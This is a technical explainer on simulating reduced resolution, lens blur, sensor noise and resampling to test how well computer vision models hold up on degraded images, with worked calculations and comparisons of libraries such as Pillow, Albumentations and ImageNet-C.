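# Simulating reduced image resolution and sensor degradation to test vision models

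## How a camera loses detail and adds noise

Simulated image degradation is a way to test computer vision models, which are programs that classify photographs or find objects in them. A tester takes sharp, clean images with known contents, lowers their resolution or adds blur or noise, and measures how much the model's performance falls. Degradation means any loss of image quality, whether a real camera causes it or software imitates it. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance on degraded images. Testers simulate degradation mainly because field data are expensive to collect, and nobody can photograph every scene with every camera at every distance.

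In a search-and-rescue trial in Croatia, a person detector missed far more people when each pixel covered more ground. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, trained the detector on photographs that drones took over Učka mountain in July 2024. Its recall, the share of the people present that it found, was 0.95 at 0.5 to 1 centimetre per pixel and 0.90 at 2.5 to 3 centimetres. Recall fell to 0.62 at 5.5 to 6 centimetres and 0.14 at 6 to 6.5 centimetres.

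In October the team flew again, once with a different drone whose built-in camera had supplied none of the training images. At 2 to 2.5 centimetres per pixel, recall with that camera was 0.37, against 0.68 on a mission flown mostly with a camera from the July flights. These results don't establish that the new camera caused the drop, because the day was foggy and the volunteers were more numerous and more scattered than in July. Another mission with the familiar camera also scored only 0.38, although that figure is unreliable because it is based on just seven labelled people. A field trial changes several conditions at once, whereas degrading the July photographs in software can simulate a different camera without adding fog, provided the software alters the images roughly as that camera would have.

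### Blur and sampling

Light goes through the stages of a digital camera in a fixed order, and one line can hold them all:

y = P( Q( S( h ∗ x ) + n ) )

Here x is the pattern of light that a perfect lens would form on the sensor. The lens blurs x by convolution (∗) with h, the point spread function, which is the spot that the camera makes of a single point of light. Convolution replaces every point of x with a copy of that spot, scaled by the point's brightness, and adds up the copies. S gathers the blurred light into pixels of a given pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring pixels), and n is the noise. Q amplifies the signal and rounds it to one of a limited number of levels. P is the processing and compression inside the camera, and y is the file that reaches the model.

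Many papers use a shorter version of this process. *RestoreDet* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) includes only blur, down-sampling and added noise, in that order. Its noise has the same average strength in bright and dark areas, whereas the strength of a real sensor's noise varies with brightness.

Some lens blur is unavoidable because light spreads as it passes the edge of the aperture. No lens can pass stripes finer than 1/(λN) cycles per millimetre, where λ is the wavelength in millimetres and N is the F-number, the focal length divided by the width of the aperture. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compares this cut-off with the limit that the pixel grid sets. The rest of the blur comes from aberrations, which are errors in where the lens focuses light. They get worse as the aperture opens.

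Phone cameras run into both problems. Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era*, simulated a telephoto phone camera while shrinking the pixel pitch from 0.75 to 0.35 micrometres and widening the aperture to match. The number of pixels per millimetre more than doubled, but before any correction for the lens, the finest horizontal detail that kept half its contrast improved by only about 50%, from 155 to 236 cycles per millimetre. The team works for a company that sells such corrections, so it has an interest in the result, though optics would predict a change in the same direction.

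Each pixel adds up the light that falls on its area into one number, which blurs the picture a little more. *Ground sample distance* is the width of the patch of the scene that one pixel covers. *Automated Aerial Animal Detection When Spatial Resolution Conditions Are Varied* (2021) gives it as pixel pitch times altitude divided by focal length, so doubling the altitude doubles it. From 55 metres, the target altitude for most of the October flights in Croatia, the familiar camera covers about 1.3 centimetres per pixel and the other drone's camera about 2.0.

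People use the word "resolution" for the ground sample distance, the pixel count of the file, and the finest detail that the optics pass, but one of these can improve while another gets worse. Verhoeven, in *Resolving some spatial resolution issues*, points out that the same 24-megapixel camera may show details of 0.01 centimetres in a picture of a Greek vase and 2 centimetres in a picture of a whole submerged temple. The difference between pixel size and optical detail is less obvious and probably misleads more people. Lin (2024) distinguishes the spacing of samples on the ground from the width to which the sensor spreads a thin line. In a later comparison of two generations of commercial satellite images, Lin (2025) found that the newer images showed less detail, because the pixels had shrunk from 1 metre to 0.7 but the spread had grown from 1.4 metres to 2.0.

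Halving the width and height of a sharp image imitates using a good lens with a coarser sensor or a more distant target, but not using a poor lens with the same sensor.

Sampling can also add patterns that were not in the scene. Under the Nyquist limit, a pixel grid can record stripes faithfully only if each cycle, one light stripe and one dark, spans more than two pixels. With pixels 2 centimetres wide on the ground, each cycle must be longer than 4 centimetres. If the stripes instead repeat every 3 centimetres, like the slats of a fine fence, pixel centres at 0, 2, 4 and 6 centimetres can land on a bright peak, two darker points and another bright peak. The image then shows stripes that repeat every 6 centimetres instead of every 3.

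These false stripes are an example of aliasing. Averaging over the full width of each pixel reduces them to about 41 percent of the original contrast. Later processing cannot reliably remove them because, as *Advanced Exposure-Time Calculations* explains, sampling mixes fine patterns with coarse ones and leaves the original ambiguous.

A lens prevents aliasing if it is blurry enough to remove the fine stripes before they reach the pixel grid. This happens when the wavelength times the F-number is at least twice the pixel pitch. Li and colleagues mention a current phone with 0.5-micrometre pixels behind an F/2.1 lens. For green light, the lens passes detail up to about 870 cycles per millimetre and the grid can record up to 1,000, so in principle the phone avoids aliasing. In practice, colour filters cover the pixels and each colour gets fewer samples, which is probably why Li and colleagues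 still saw false patterns on their line charts when they used conventional processing. Shrinking an image in software can also cause aliasing, and the amount depends on the resampling kernel, the rule that weights old pixels to compute a new one.

### Noise, bits and processing

Photons arrive at random, so two pixels under the same light collect different numbers of electrons. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, states that the variance of this count, called shot noise, equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore varies by about 100, or 1 percent, and a pixel that collects 100 varies by 10, or 10 percent. Better electronics do not reduce shot noise, and *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) notes that even a perfect sensor has it.

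Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, with or without light. This dark current adds to the count in proportion to the exposure time and rises steeply with temperature. The previous edition of the EMVA standard modelled it as doubling each time the temperature rose by a fixed number of degrees. The 2021 edition dropped that formula because many modern sensors do not follow it.

Then comes read noise, a random error that the electronics add each time they read a pixel, whatever its brightness. The standard combines everything so far into one expression for the variance of the final number:

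total variance = K² ( N + d² ) + 1/12

N is the mean number of electrons that light frees. The term d is the dark noise, which combines read noise and variation in the dark current, and K is the gain, in digital steps per electron. The 1/12 comes from rounding to whole steps.

Sources disagree about which noise matters most in dim light. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) names shot noise. *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module*, part of the documentation for the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source package for degrading test images, names read noise. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the sensor. Shot noise exceeds read noise when the electron count is greater than the square of the read noise. For a sensor with a read noise of 25 electrons, the value in NRTK's code example, that threshold is 625 electrons. For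 a sensor with a read noise of 2 electrons, it is 4 electrons, so shot noise dominates in almost any usable picture. A tester who wants to imitate a cheap camera at dusk therefore needs to know the read noise of its sensor.

Some errors stay the same from one picture to the next. Pixels differ slightly in their offset and sensitivity, and on many sensors whole rows or columns differ together. EMVA does not call these errors noise because they are constant. They can still disturb image-processing software, especially when they form stripes. Adding independent random noise to each pixel does not reproduce them.

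Rounding can be harmless or severe, depending on the bit depth, which is the number of bits that store each pixel value. NRTK's default sensor holds up to 100,000 electrons and uses 12 bits, so its 4,096 levels are about 24 electrons apart. The typical rounding error is then 7 electrons, less than the read noise in the example above. At 8 bits, the levels are 391 electrons apart and the error is about 113, much larger than the read noise. At 4 bits, only 16 levels remain. Ordinary 8-bit photographs still look fine because cameras first convert at a higher bit depth, then apply a tone curve that gives the shadows more of the final levels.

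That tone curve is part of P, the last step. A colour sensor records one colour per pixel, so the camera must fill in the other two (demosaicing). It also balances the colours, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator of robot cameras, follows the physical order by applying shot noise, read noise, gain and rounding before this processing.

The order matters because processing changes the noise. EMVA's linear standard excludes images that have been demosaiced, denoised or sharpened, because their neighbouring pixels no longer vary independently. In a finished photograph, the noise has spread into soft blotches, and the camera may have removed most of it from smooth areas. Software that adds random noise to every pixel of a finished photograph puts the noise n after the processing P, which gives an image that few cameras would produce.

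*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tried to measure how much each stage reduces a model's accuracy at detecting ships in satellite images. Starting from sharp scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships, the study applied blur, coarser sampling and brightness-dependent noise, in that order, and trained three small detectors afresh at each setting. Its main score was average precision, which combines missed ships and false alarms, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Going from 1-metre to 2-metre pixels lowered the score by 3.9 to 7.8 points on average, depending on the type of degradation and the detector. With 1-metre pixels, blur alone lowered one detector's score from 41 to 33, but only at extreme settings. Severe blur and severe noise together lowered scores more than either alone, for every detector at both pixel sizes.

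The small differences are not very reliable because each setting had only one training run. For example, one detector scored 27.1 at the study's normal noise level and 29.6 with much more noise, presumably by luck. The large losses at the most extreme settings are much harder to explain by chance.

### What a robustness test consists of

To test a model, the tester applies a transformation to clean, labelled images at several strengths, runs the model on every version and plots its score against the strength. In this field, a *corruption* is a simulated degradation that a fixed algorithm applies to a clean test image. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied 59 transformations, each at five numbered levels of severity, to the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday scenes.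 They reported how far a detector's average precision fell below its score on the clean images.

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis apply the procedure to the case of an engineer who must certify a detector before it ships on a drone. They want such tests to show, among other things, whether the detector would still work if the sensor changed from 16-bit to 8-bit. A companion example, NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, runs a test of that kind on a single drone photograph, with bit depths from 1 to 16. It first checks that an unchanged image scores a perfect 1.0. The score stays at 1.0 down to about 9 or 10 bits and drops significantly at lower bit depths.

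The threshold in that curve applies only to the simulated sensor's conversion step and to this one scene. It is not evidence against 8-bit files, because the photograph came from a JPEG, which stores 8 bits per colour, and the detector had found 23 objects in it without trouble. The reference answers were the detector's own output on the clean image. Scoring this way needs no human labels, but it measures only consistency with that output, so a person the detector missed in the clean photograph never counts against it.

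Testers need to choose the range of degradation strengths as carefully as the score. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* advises them to use realistic values and to decide before the test how large a drop in the score would matter. Even the toolkit's own sample pictures include an unrealistic value, a read noise of 500,000 electrons labelled "light", when the default sensor can hold only 100,000.

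Testers disagree most about which transformation belongs in this procedure. Some favour simple operations on finished images, such as blurring, pixelating or adding random noise. They defend these as stress tests that need not match any particular camera. The best-known example is the benchmark ImageNet-C. Others want to simulate the sensor from its physical parameters, with tools such as the pyBSM library, which NRTK's sensor module relies on. Still others accept only images from real degraded cameras, or at least real photographs of prints and screens taken under controlled conditions. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, object to each approach because operations on a finished image cannot restore what the original camera lost, a simulator is still an approximation, and a photograph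 of a print has the print's flaws as well as the camera's.

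## Downscaling and pixelation

Downscaling is the simplest way to imitate a camera with fewer pixels. To shrink an image by a factor of k in each direction, software first applies a low-pass filter, a blur that removes detail too fine for the new grid, and then keeps every k-th pixel along each row and column. Most models require inputs of a certain size, so testers usually enlarge the small image to its original dimensions. This restores the number of pixels but none of the lost detail. Enlarging by copying each pixel into a block of identical ones produces pixelation.

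Downscaling by a factor of k = 4 shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to 56 by 56, so each new pixel replaces 16 old ones. The new pixel's value depends on the resampling kernel.

### Resampling kernels

If software downscales a row of alternating black and white pixels (0 255 0 255 0 255) by keeping every second pixel without filtering, the result is a false flat value, either all 0 or all 255 depending on where it starts. Averaging each pair instead gives a uniform grey of 127.5. Keeping every third pixel gives 0 255 0 255 again, but each stripe now represents three times the original width. Averaging each group of three weakens these false stripes to 85 and 170 but doesn't remove them, so even an area average lets some aliasing through.

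*Concepts*, a page in the manual for the widely used Python image library Pillow, defines the common kernels. Nearest-neighbour uses only one pixel. The area average ("box" in Pillow) weights all the pixels in a block equally. Bilinear weights decrease linearly with distance from the centre of the new pixel. Bicubic weights follow a smooth curve that dips below zero before it ends. Lanczos uses a shortened version of the sinc function, a rippling curve that would separate coarse detail from fine perfectly if it extended infinitely.

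The kernel's width matters at least as much as its shape. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explain in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that the kernel has to widen in proportion to k, because a coarser grid can hold less detail. Many programs keep the width fixed and interpolate between the few old pixels nearest to each new centre, which works for enlarging but skips most of the image when shrinking. The figures below are calculated from the kernel formulas for k = 4. The last column assumes that every pixel has independent noise of the same strength.

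| Kernel | Old pixels that contribute to each new one | Standard deviation of the noise divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 4 | 2 |
| Area average | 16 | 4 |
| Bilinear, widened | 64 | 6.1 |
| Bicubic, widened | 256 | 4.9 |
| Lanczos, widened | 576 | 4.5 |

At k = 4, fixed-width bilinear uses only the middle two of every four pixels in a row. It turns the repeating pattern 0 255 255 0 into solid white, whereas the widened version gives 127.5. At k = 3, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly on the centre of an old one, which gets all the weight, so the result is the same as nearest-neighbour sampling. At k = 2, the result equals the area average, so testing a resizing function only by halving an image will miss the fault.

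*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) confirms the match at k = 2 by a different method. The study searched for pairs of different images that become bit-for-bit identical when software halves their resolution. Adding 1 to one pixel and subtracting 1 from its neighbour doesn't change the output of area averaging or fixed-width bilinear resizing, but it does change the output of Lanczos or widened bicubic. The information lost in downscaling therefore depends on the kernel as well as the scale.

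Pillow's manual rates Lanczos best for downscaling, followed by bicubic, with the area average and bilinear rated much lower. *OPTED* (2026), which prepared eyelid photographs for diagnosing trachoma, found a similar order. It scored each kernel by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the result is closer to a reference image. Lanczos scored 39.2 dB, bicubic 38.4, bilinear 37.2 and nearest-neighbour 33.9.

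These rankings are based on how well a kernel preserves the original, which is the right goal for preparing medical images but not for imitating a coarser sensor. The area average most closely matches how a real pixel gathers light, despite its low rating. Bicubic and Lanczos also sharpen edges, because some of their weights are negative. If a row steps from 50 to 200 in the middle of a pair of pixels, halving it by area average gives 50, 125, 200. Pillow's bicubic filter gives 50, 43, 125, 207, 200, adding a dark and a bright fringe that were not in the scene. Sharpening inside a camera makes similar fringes, but a tester who wants them should add them deliberately at the processing stage.

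### Pixelation in ImageNet-C and Albumentations

The best-known version of pixelation comes from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet photographs. They describe pixelation in one line, as what happens when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. The code is more exact. In the copy that the machine-learning package YAMLE adapted for images of different sizes, the function shrinks the image with Pillow's box filter and enlarges it with the same filter. Box enlarging is equivalent to nearest-neighbour, so the second step only copies pixels. For an image 224 pixels wide, the five severity levels are:

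| Severity level | Scale factor | Width after shrinking | Share of the pixel count that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 134 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 112 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 89 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56 | 6% |

Only levels 2 and 5 divide the image evenly. At level 1, 90 of the 134 new columns each come from two old columns, and the other 44 each come from one. The rows divide in the same way, so the blocks vary in size and about 4% of the pixels are unchanged. No sensor has pixels that vary in size like this, but the difference probably matters little for a stress test.

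The strength of each level also depends on the image size. YAMLE uses factors from 0.9 down to 0.5 for images 64 pixels wide, and from 0.95 down to 0.65 for images of 32 pixels or fewer. Level 5 on a 64-pixel image removes the same proportion of pixels as level 2 on a 224-pixel image. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the benchmark's code, accepts only images of 224 by 224. A tester with larger photographs must shrink or crop them first, which discards detail or part of the scene before any corruption is applied.

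Albumentations, a library that alters images for training and testing, offers a similar transformation named Downscale. Its default scale is also 0.25, so it also produces blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. But it uses nearest-neighbour interpolation both to shrink the image and to enlarge it, so each block repeats one of the 16 original pixels, whereas an ImageNet-C block at level 5 holds the average of all 16. The two results look alike on a plain wall, but on a fence or a patterned shirt Downscale can produce false stripes (aliasing) that ImageNet-C mostly suppresses. The documentation says that nearest-neighbour looks pixelated and that linear or cubic interpolation looks smoother, but it doesn't mention aliasing.

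Downscale also has a default probability of 0.5, so it leaves about half the images clean. This suits training, where variety is useful, but it distorts test results. A classifier with 80% accuracy on clean images and 50% on degraded ones would appear to score about 65% on degraded images. The tester should set the probability to 1 and choose an area-average kernel for the shrinking step.

Sources disagree on what pixelation represents. Hendrycks and Dietterich class it as a "digital" corruption. Albumentations describes its Downscale transform as simulating "resolution or compression loss". Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, put pixelation in a compression category with JPEG, separate from their camera category, which contains only shifts and rotations. They report that all their models handled compression poorly. That result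 is weak evidence about low-resolution cameras, because the category combines pixelation with JPEG artifacts.

### Differences between libraries

Two programs given the same instruction, such as "bilinear, 299 pixels", can produce visibly different images. Parmar and colleagues measured how much this affects a neural network. They shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several libraries and compared each set with the same photographs shrunk by Pillow's bicubic filter. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a classification network and compares the statistics of its internal features. Identical sets score 0.

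Pillow's bilinear filter, which widens with the downscaling factor, scored 0.64. The fixed-width bilinear functions that common FID programs took from the neural network frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch scored 4.34 and 4.36, and nearest-neighbour sampling scored 7.43. Switching the kernel from bicubic to bilinear thus mattered much less than failing to widen it. Recent image generators typically differed from one another by less than 1 on such faces, and in some comparisons the choice of resizing function could change which generator, or which stage of its training, scored best.

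FID measures a shift in a network's features, not how many images the network would misclassify. But the network's final decision depends on those features, so a tester can reasonably expect some change in accuracy too. An older version of the documentation for PyTorch's *Resize* warned that the mismatch between resized Pillow images and PyTorch tensors "may lead to significant differences in the performance of a network".

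Some of these differences have since disappeared. According to PyTorch's current documentation, version 0.17 of torchvision, its image library, turned anti-aliasing on by default for bilinear and bicubic resizing. Pillow made the same change much earlier. According to its release notes, shrinking an image with the older bilinear and bicubic filters had given quality close to nearest-neighbour. Old robustness scores may therefore reflect aliasing that the same code would no longer produce.

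OpenCV, another common library, still defaults to linear interpolation in its resize function, even though its *Geometric Transformations of Images* recommends the area method for shrinking. *enum cv::InterpolationFlags*, a copy of OpenCV's reference pages, describes the area method as free of moiré, the wavy patterns that aliasing makes.

Two benchmarks treat such mismatches as a separate kind of degradation. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) prepared versions of ImageNet with three image decoders and six resizing methods (nearest, bilinear and cubic from both OpenCV and Pillow). It stored the results as raw arrays because saving them as JPEG files would have altered them again. *SysNoise* (2023) found that accuracy fell when the program that decoded the JPEG files differed between training and use. A tester can therefore record a loss of accuracy caused by the software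 rather than by resolution. One safeguard is to run the clean images through the same decoder and final resize as the degraded ones.

Saving the degraded images as JPEGs can degrade them further, which a lossless format such as PNG avoids. Parmar and colleagues found that JPEG compression changed the network's features more for small images than for large ones. At 256 pixels, Pillow's default JPEG quality of 75 alone produced an FID of about 21, several times the effect of any resizing function. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C's images as JPEGs, but compressed them only lightly.

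### Resizing inside the model

Most models resize their input, which can remove the effect of pixelation. Suppose a tester pixelates a photograph 1,344 pixels wide by averaging each 4 by 4 block, and the model then shrinks the image to 336 pixels wide by area averaging. Each block becomes a single pixel of the same value. The model therefore receives the same image as it would have from the clean photograph, so the pixelation cannot lower its score.

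Blur and noise behave similarly. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested three vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures) that shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels. Degrading the full-size images hardly changed how often the models followed the visual evidence. Applying the same levels of degradation after the resize lowered that rate to between 0.34 and 0.37 at the strongest blur. A fitted weight for the influence of image clarity was between −0.01 and 0.07 when the images were degraded before the resize, and between 0.31 and 0.33 when they were degraded after it. Each pair of runs used the same items and code and differed only in the resize, so the comparison isolates the cause unusually well.

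The right order depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out how a network copes with blurry input, the tester should degrade the image at the network's input size. To find out whether a worse camera would harm a working system, the tester should degrade the image at the camera's resolution and leave the system's own resizing in place. A flat curve in the second test means the system was already discarding the detail that the better camera supplied. This is a real finding, but it should not be reported as robustness to blur.

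The order is harder to control when the model runs as an online service. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured which sizes of detail survive these services' resizing, and found that part of an image can fail to reach the model even when the user sends the whole image. The tester therefore has to find the smallest detail that gets through before choosing severity levels.

Enlarging an image can also change a model's answers. AllSpark Team (2026), in *ResVision*, found that bicubic enlargement of a whole image narrowed the accuracy gap between answering in a single pass and answering after repeated zooming, even though it added no information. The team's explanation is that a vision-language model cuts an image into patches and encodes fine patterns within a patch poorly, so a pattern is easier to use when it is spread over more patches. *Know When to Zoom* cites other work in which enlarging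 or padding lowered the accuracy of open models. Because enlargement can help or hurt, a low score after shrinking and enlarging an image cannot be attributed entirely to lost detail. Testers can estimate the effect of enlargement by repeating that step with two or three kernels and comparing the scores.

### Noise after averaging

Downscaling by averaging also reduces noise, which is its biggest difference from many real cameras. If the noise is independent between pixels, averaging a block of k by k pixels divides the noise variance by k² and the standard deviation by k. Nearest-neighbour sampling does not average pixels, so it leaves the noise just as strong.

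Take a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average, with a read noise of 5 electrons. Shot noise contributes a variance of 100 and read noise 25, for a total of 125. The signal-to-noise ratio, the mean signal divided by its standard deviation, is

100 / √125 ≈ 8.9

Averaging 4 by 4 pixels leaves the signal at 100 and divides the standard deviation by 4, so the ratio rises to 35.8. A real pixel with 16 times the area does slightly better. It collects 1,600 electrons, and the electronics read it once instead of 16 times:

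1,600 / √(1,600 + 25) ≈ 39.7

In this example, then, area averaging understates the signal-to-noise ratio of a larger pixel by about 10%. The gap grows in dim light, where read noise makes up more of the total noise. At 4 electrons per small pixel, averaging gives a ratio of 3.0, while a real large pixel gives 6.8. If the small pixels' read noise is as high as 5 electrons, a tester who uses averaged daylight photographs to simulate a large-pixel camera at night would seriously underrate that camera.

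### Larger pixels and greater distance

A target four times as far away also covers a sixteenth as many pixels, but in clear air and with the same exposure, each pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is still 8.9. The lens receives a sixteenth as much light from each point of the target, but each pixel covers 16 times as much of the target's surface, so it still collects 100 electrons. The same holds for a cheaper camera that has fewer pixels of the same size and read noise, behind a shorter lens with the same F-number.

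Plain downscaling gives 35.8 in these cases, so it makes a distant target four times too clean. To correct this, the tester has to add back the variance that averaging removed:

added variance = (1 − 1/k²) × (N + r²)

N is the mean number of electrons per pixel and r is the read noise. With k = 4, averaging leaves a variance of 7.8. Restoring the missing 117.2 requires adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10.8 electrons. A pixel with 10,000 electrons requires a standard deviation of about 97 electrons, so the added noise must vary with brightness across the image.

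Some testers may prefer to treat the downscaled image as noise-free and add the full simulated sensor noise to it. The noise left over from the original image then makes the result 3% too noisy at k = 4, which is negligible, and 12% too noisy at k = 2.

Blur needs the same correction, because the lens spreads a point over the same number of pixels whether the target is near or far. If the blur has a bell-shaped profile with a standard deviation of about 2 pixels, shrinking the photograph by a factor of 4 reduces that to half a pixel, and the simulated distant target comes out too sharp. To correct this, the tester would add a blur with a standard deviation of √(2² − 0.5²), or about 1.9 pixels, after shrinking and before adding the noise. Haze over the longer path would also reduce contrast, which resizing does not reproduce.

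The default downscaling in Albumentations reproduces the noise of a distant target correctly, because nearest-neighbour sampling leaves the ratio at 8.9. However, it renders the scene incorrectly, because it doesn't average the light over the whole patch each pixel covers, as a real sensor does. ImageNet-C's pixelation produces little aliasing but too little noise. The benchmark includes noise corruptions, but it applies them to full-resolution images and never combines them with pixelation.

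Enlargement should come last, so that every pixel in an enlarged block has the same noise error, as it would in a real low-resolution image. Noise added after enlargement varies within each block, as if the coarse sensor had recorded grain finer than its own pixels.

### Gamma-encoded files

All of these sums count electrons, but the values in an ordinary image file are not proportional to light, because the camera applies a tone curve, often loosely called gamma. In the common sRGB encoding, half the maximum light has the value 188, so that is the correct average for equal black and white stripes. Averaging their file values instead gives 127.5, which represents only about 21% of the maximum light.

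Averaging file values over an area darkens fine, high-contrast patterns. For equal black and white stripes, the average file value is about 128, but a coarse sensor would record half the light of solid white, and its file would contain 188. The error shrinks quickly as contrast falls. For neighbouring values of 100 and 150, averaging the file values gives 125 and averaging the light gives 128.

The curve has a larger effect on the noise. Suppose that 1,000 electrons give the maximum file value of 255, and that the file value is proportional to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, a common approximation. A pixel with 100 electrons has noise of 11 electrons, and one with 900 has noise of 30. In the file, this noise is about 4.5 levels in the dark pixel and 3.7 in the bright one. The dark pixel becomes the noisier of the two because the curve is steeper in the shadows than in the highlights.

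The shot-noise function in YAMLE's copy of ImageNet-C does not account for this. It treats the file value as the amount of light, scales it so that white equals 60 photons at severity level 1 and 3 photons at level 5, and draws a random count. For the two pixels above, it would make the noise about 1.6 times as strong in the bright pixel as in the dark one, while the realistic ratio is 0.8. The function is acceptable for a general stress test but does not imitate shot noise in a finished photograph well.

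A more faithful simulation first converts the file's pixel values back to amounts of light. It then averages them, adds any missing blur and noise, applies the tone curve again and enlarges the result. The tester must also decide how many electrons correspond to white, which the file doesn't record. Simulators such as pyBSM calculate this number from the lens, the exposure and the sensor.

Even then, the formula for the added noise assumes independent errors, which finished photographs rarely have. If the errors in a block of 16 pixels have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, averaging halves the standard deviation instead of quartering it. The downscaled image then keeps a quarter of the original variance, so the tester should add back three quarters of it rather than the fifteen sixteenths the formula gives. In smooth areas that the camera has denoised, averaging has little noise left to reduce,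 and the tester has to add nearly the full amount. Measuring the noise on a flat patch of the downscaled image, such as clear sky or a blank wall, is safer than relying on the formula.

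## Superpixel segmentation

Superpixel segmentation divides an image into connected groups of similar pixels, called superpixels, whose borders tend to follow the edges of objects. Filling each superpixel with its average colour turns a photograph into irregular patches of flat colour. Pixelation also averages colours, but over squares placed without regard to object edges.

Researchers devised superpixels to reduce later processing, not to imitate cameras. *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) introduced the usual algorithm, simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC). One of the paper's applications is finding cell structures in electron micrographs, which are very large but for which "reducing the resolution is not an option". SLIC therefore aims to keep detail that downscaling would lose, which makes it an odd tool for simulating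 low resolution.

### How SLIC draws the regions

For an image of N pixels and a target of K regions, SLIC works as follows.

1. Place K starting points, or seeds, on a square grid with spacing S = √(N/K). Shift each seed to the flattest spot among the 3 by 3 pixels around it, so that it doesn't start on an edge or a noisy pixel.
2. Search a window of 2S by 2S pixels around each seed. Give every pixel to the seed with the smallest distance D, which combines colour and position.
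3. Move each seed to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
5. Find pixels that have become cut off from the rest of their region and give them to a nearby one.

The distance is

D = √( d_c² + m² (d_s / S)² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour and d_s is the distance in pixels. SLIC measures colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal steps look roughly equal to people. Its lightness values run from 0 to 100. The compactness weight m sets how much position counts relative to colour. Achanta and colleagues use m = 10 by default and suggest values from 1 to 40.

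In an image of 256 by 256 pixels divided into 1,024 regions, S is 8. Suppose a pixel lies 4 pixels from seed A, whose colour differs from its own by 30, and 7 pixels from seed B, whose colour differs by only 2. With the compactness weight m set to 10, the distance to A is 30.4 and the distance to B is 9.0, so the pixel joins B although A is closer in the image. With m = 40, the distances are nearly equal, at 36.1 and 35.1. At much higher values of m, position dominates and the regions become nearly square, so the result approaches ordinary pixelation.

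It also determines which edges survive. No pixel in a seed's window is more than S√2 from the seed, so with m = 10 position can add at most about 14 to the distance. An edge with a colour difference above 14 outweighs position if a seed of the right colour is within reach. SLIC may average across a weaker edge. Between two greys, a difference of 14 is roughly the step from file value 100 to 135, so a person in a grey jacket on grey rock could lose part of their outline.

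Superpixel segmentation can lose even strong outlines. Achanta and colleagues divided photographs from the Berkeley segmentation dataset into about 500 superpixels each and found that 82% of the edges people had drawn lay within two pixels of a SLIC border. With a plain grid of the same number of cells, roughly half of the edges would lie that close to a border by chance.

### Replacing regions with their average colour

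Two Python libraries, Albumentations and the older imgaug, turn SLIC into a ready-made transformation. Both divide the image into superpixels and then decide at random, for each one, whether to fill it with its average colour or leave it alone. imgaug's *augmenters.segmentation* gives examples with 16 to 144 segments and replacement probabilities from 0 to 1. Albumentations' *Superpixels* lists these main settings:

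| Setting | What it controls | Default | Value for a repeatable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_segments_range | Approximate number of superpixels | 100 | A fixed number for each severity level |
| p_replace_range | Probability of replacing each superpixel | 0 to 0.1, drawn for each image | 1 |
| max_size | Longest side at which SLIC runs | 128 pixels | None |
| p | Probability of changing the image at all | 0.5 | 1 |

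The explanatory text on the same page gives different defaults (15 to 120 segments and a replacement probability of 0.1 to 0.3), so a tester should set every value explicitly. There is no setting for compactness.

The maximum size adds a hidden downscaling step. By default, Albumentations shrinks any image with a side longer than 128 pixels to fit that limit, runs SLIC, fills the chosen regions and enlarges the result to the original dimensions. The shrinking is meant to save time, since SLIC took about 15 seconds on a 2,048 by 1,536 image when Achanta and colleagues timed it on a dual-core computer. According to the documentation, resizing also affects the regions that keep their own pixels. imgaug has the same default for most of its closely related Voronoi transformations, which average over cells that don't depend on the image's content, and its documentation includes the same caution.

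At the default settings, the downscaling, a side effect, changes the image more than the intended replacement of regions. On average, the transformation replaces 5 of the 100 regions and only downscales the other 95. A photograph 224 pixels wide keeps about 33% of its pixel count, slightly less than at level 1 of ImageNet-C's pixelation. A square photograph 1,024 pixels wide keeps one pixel in 64, whereas ImageNet-C's most severe level keeps one in 16. The default interpolation is OpenCV's fixed-width linear method, which uses only 4 of every 64 pixels at this scale. A tester who ran the defaults on large photographs and saw accuracy fall would mostly be measuring the effect of this crude downscaling.

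Replacing every region does not remove the problem. SLIC still draws the region borders on the shrunken image, where each pixel is 8 original pixels wide and the colours on either side of an edge have already mixed. With 1,024 regions, each would contain only 16 shrunken pixels. Setting the maximum size to None avoids these problems but makes the test slower.

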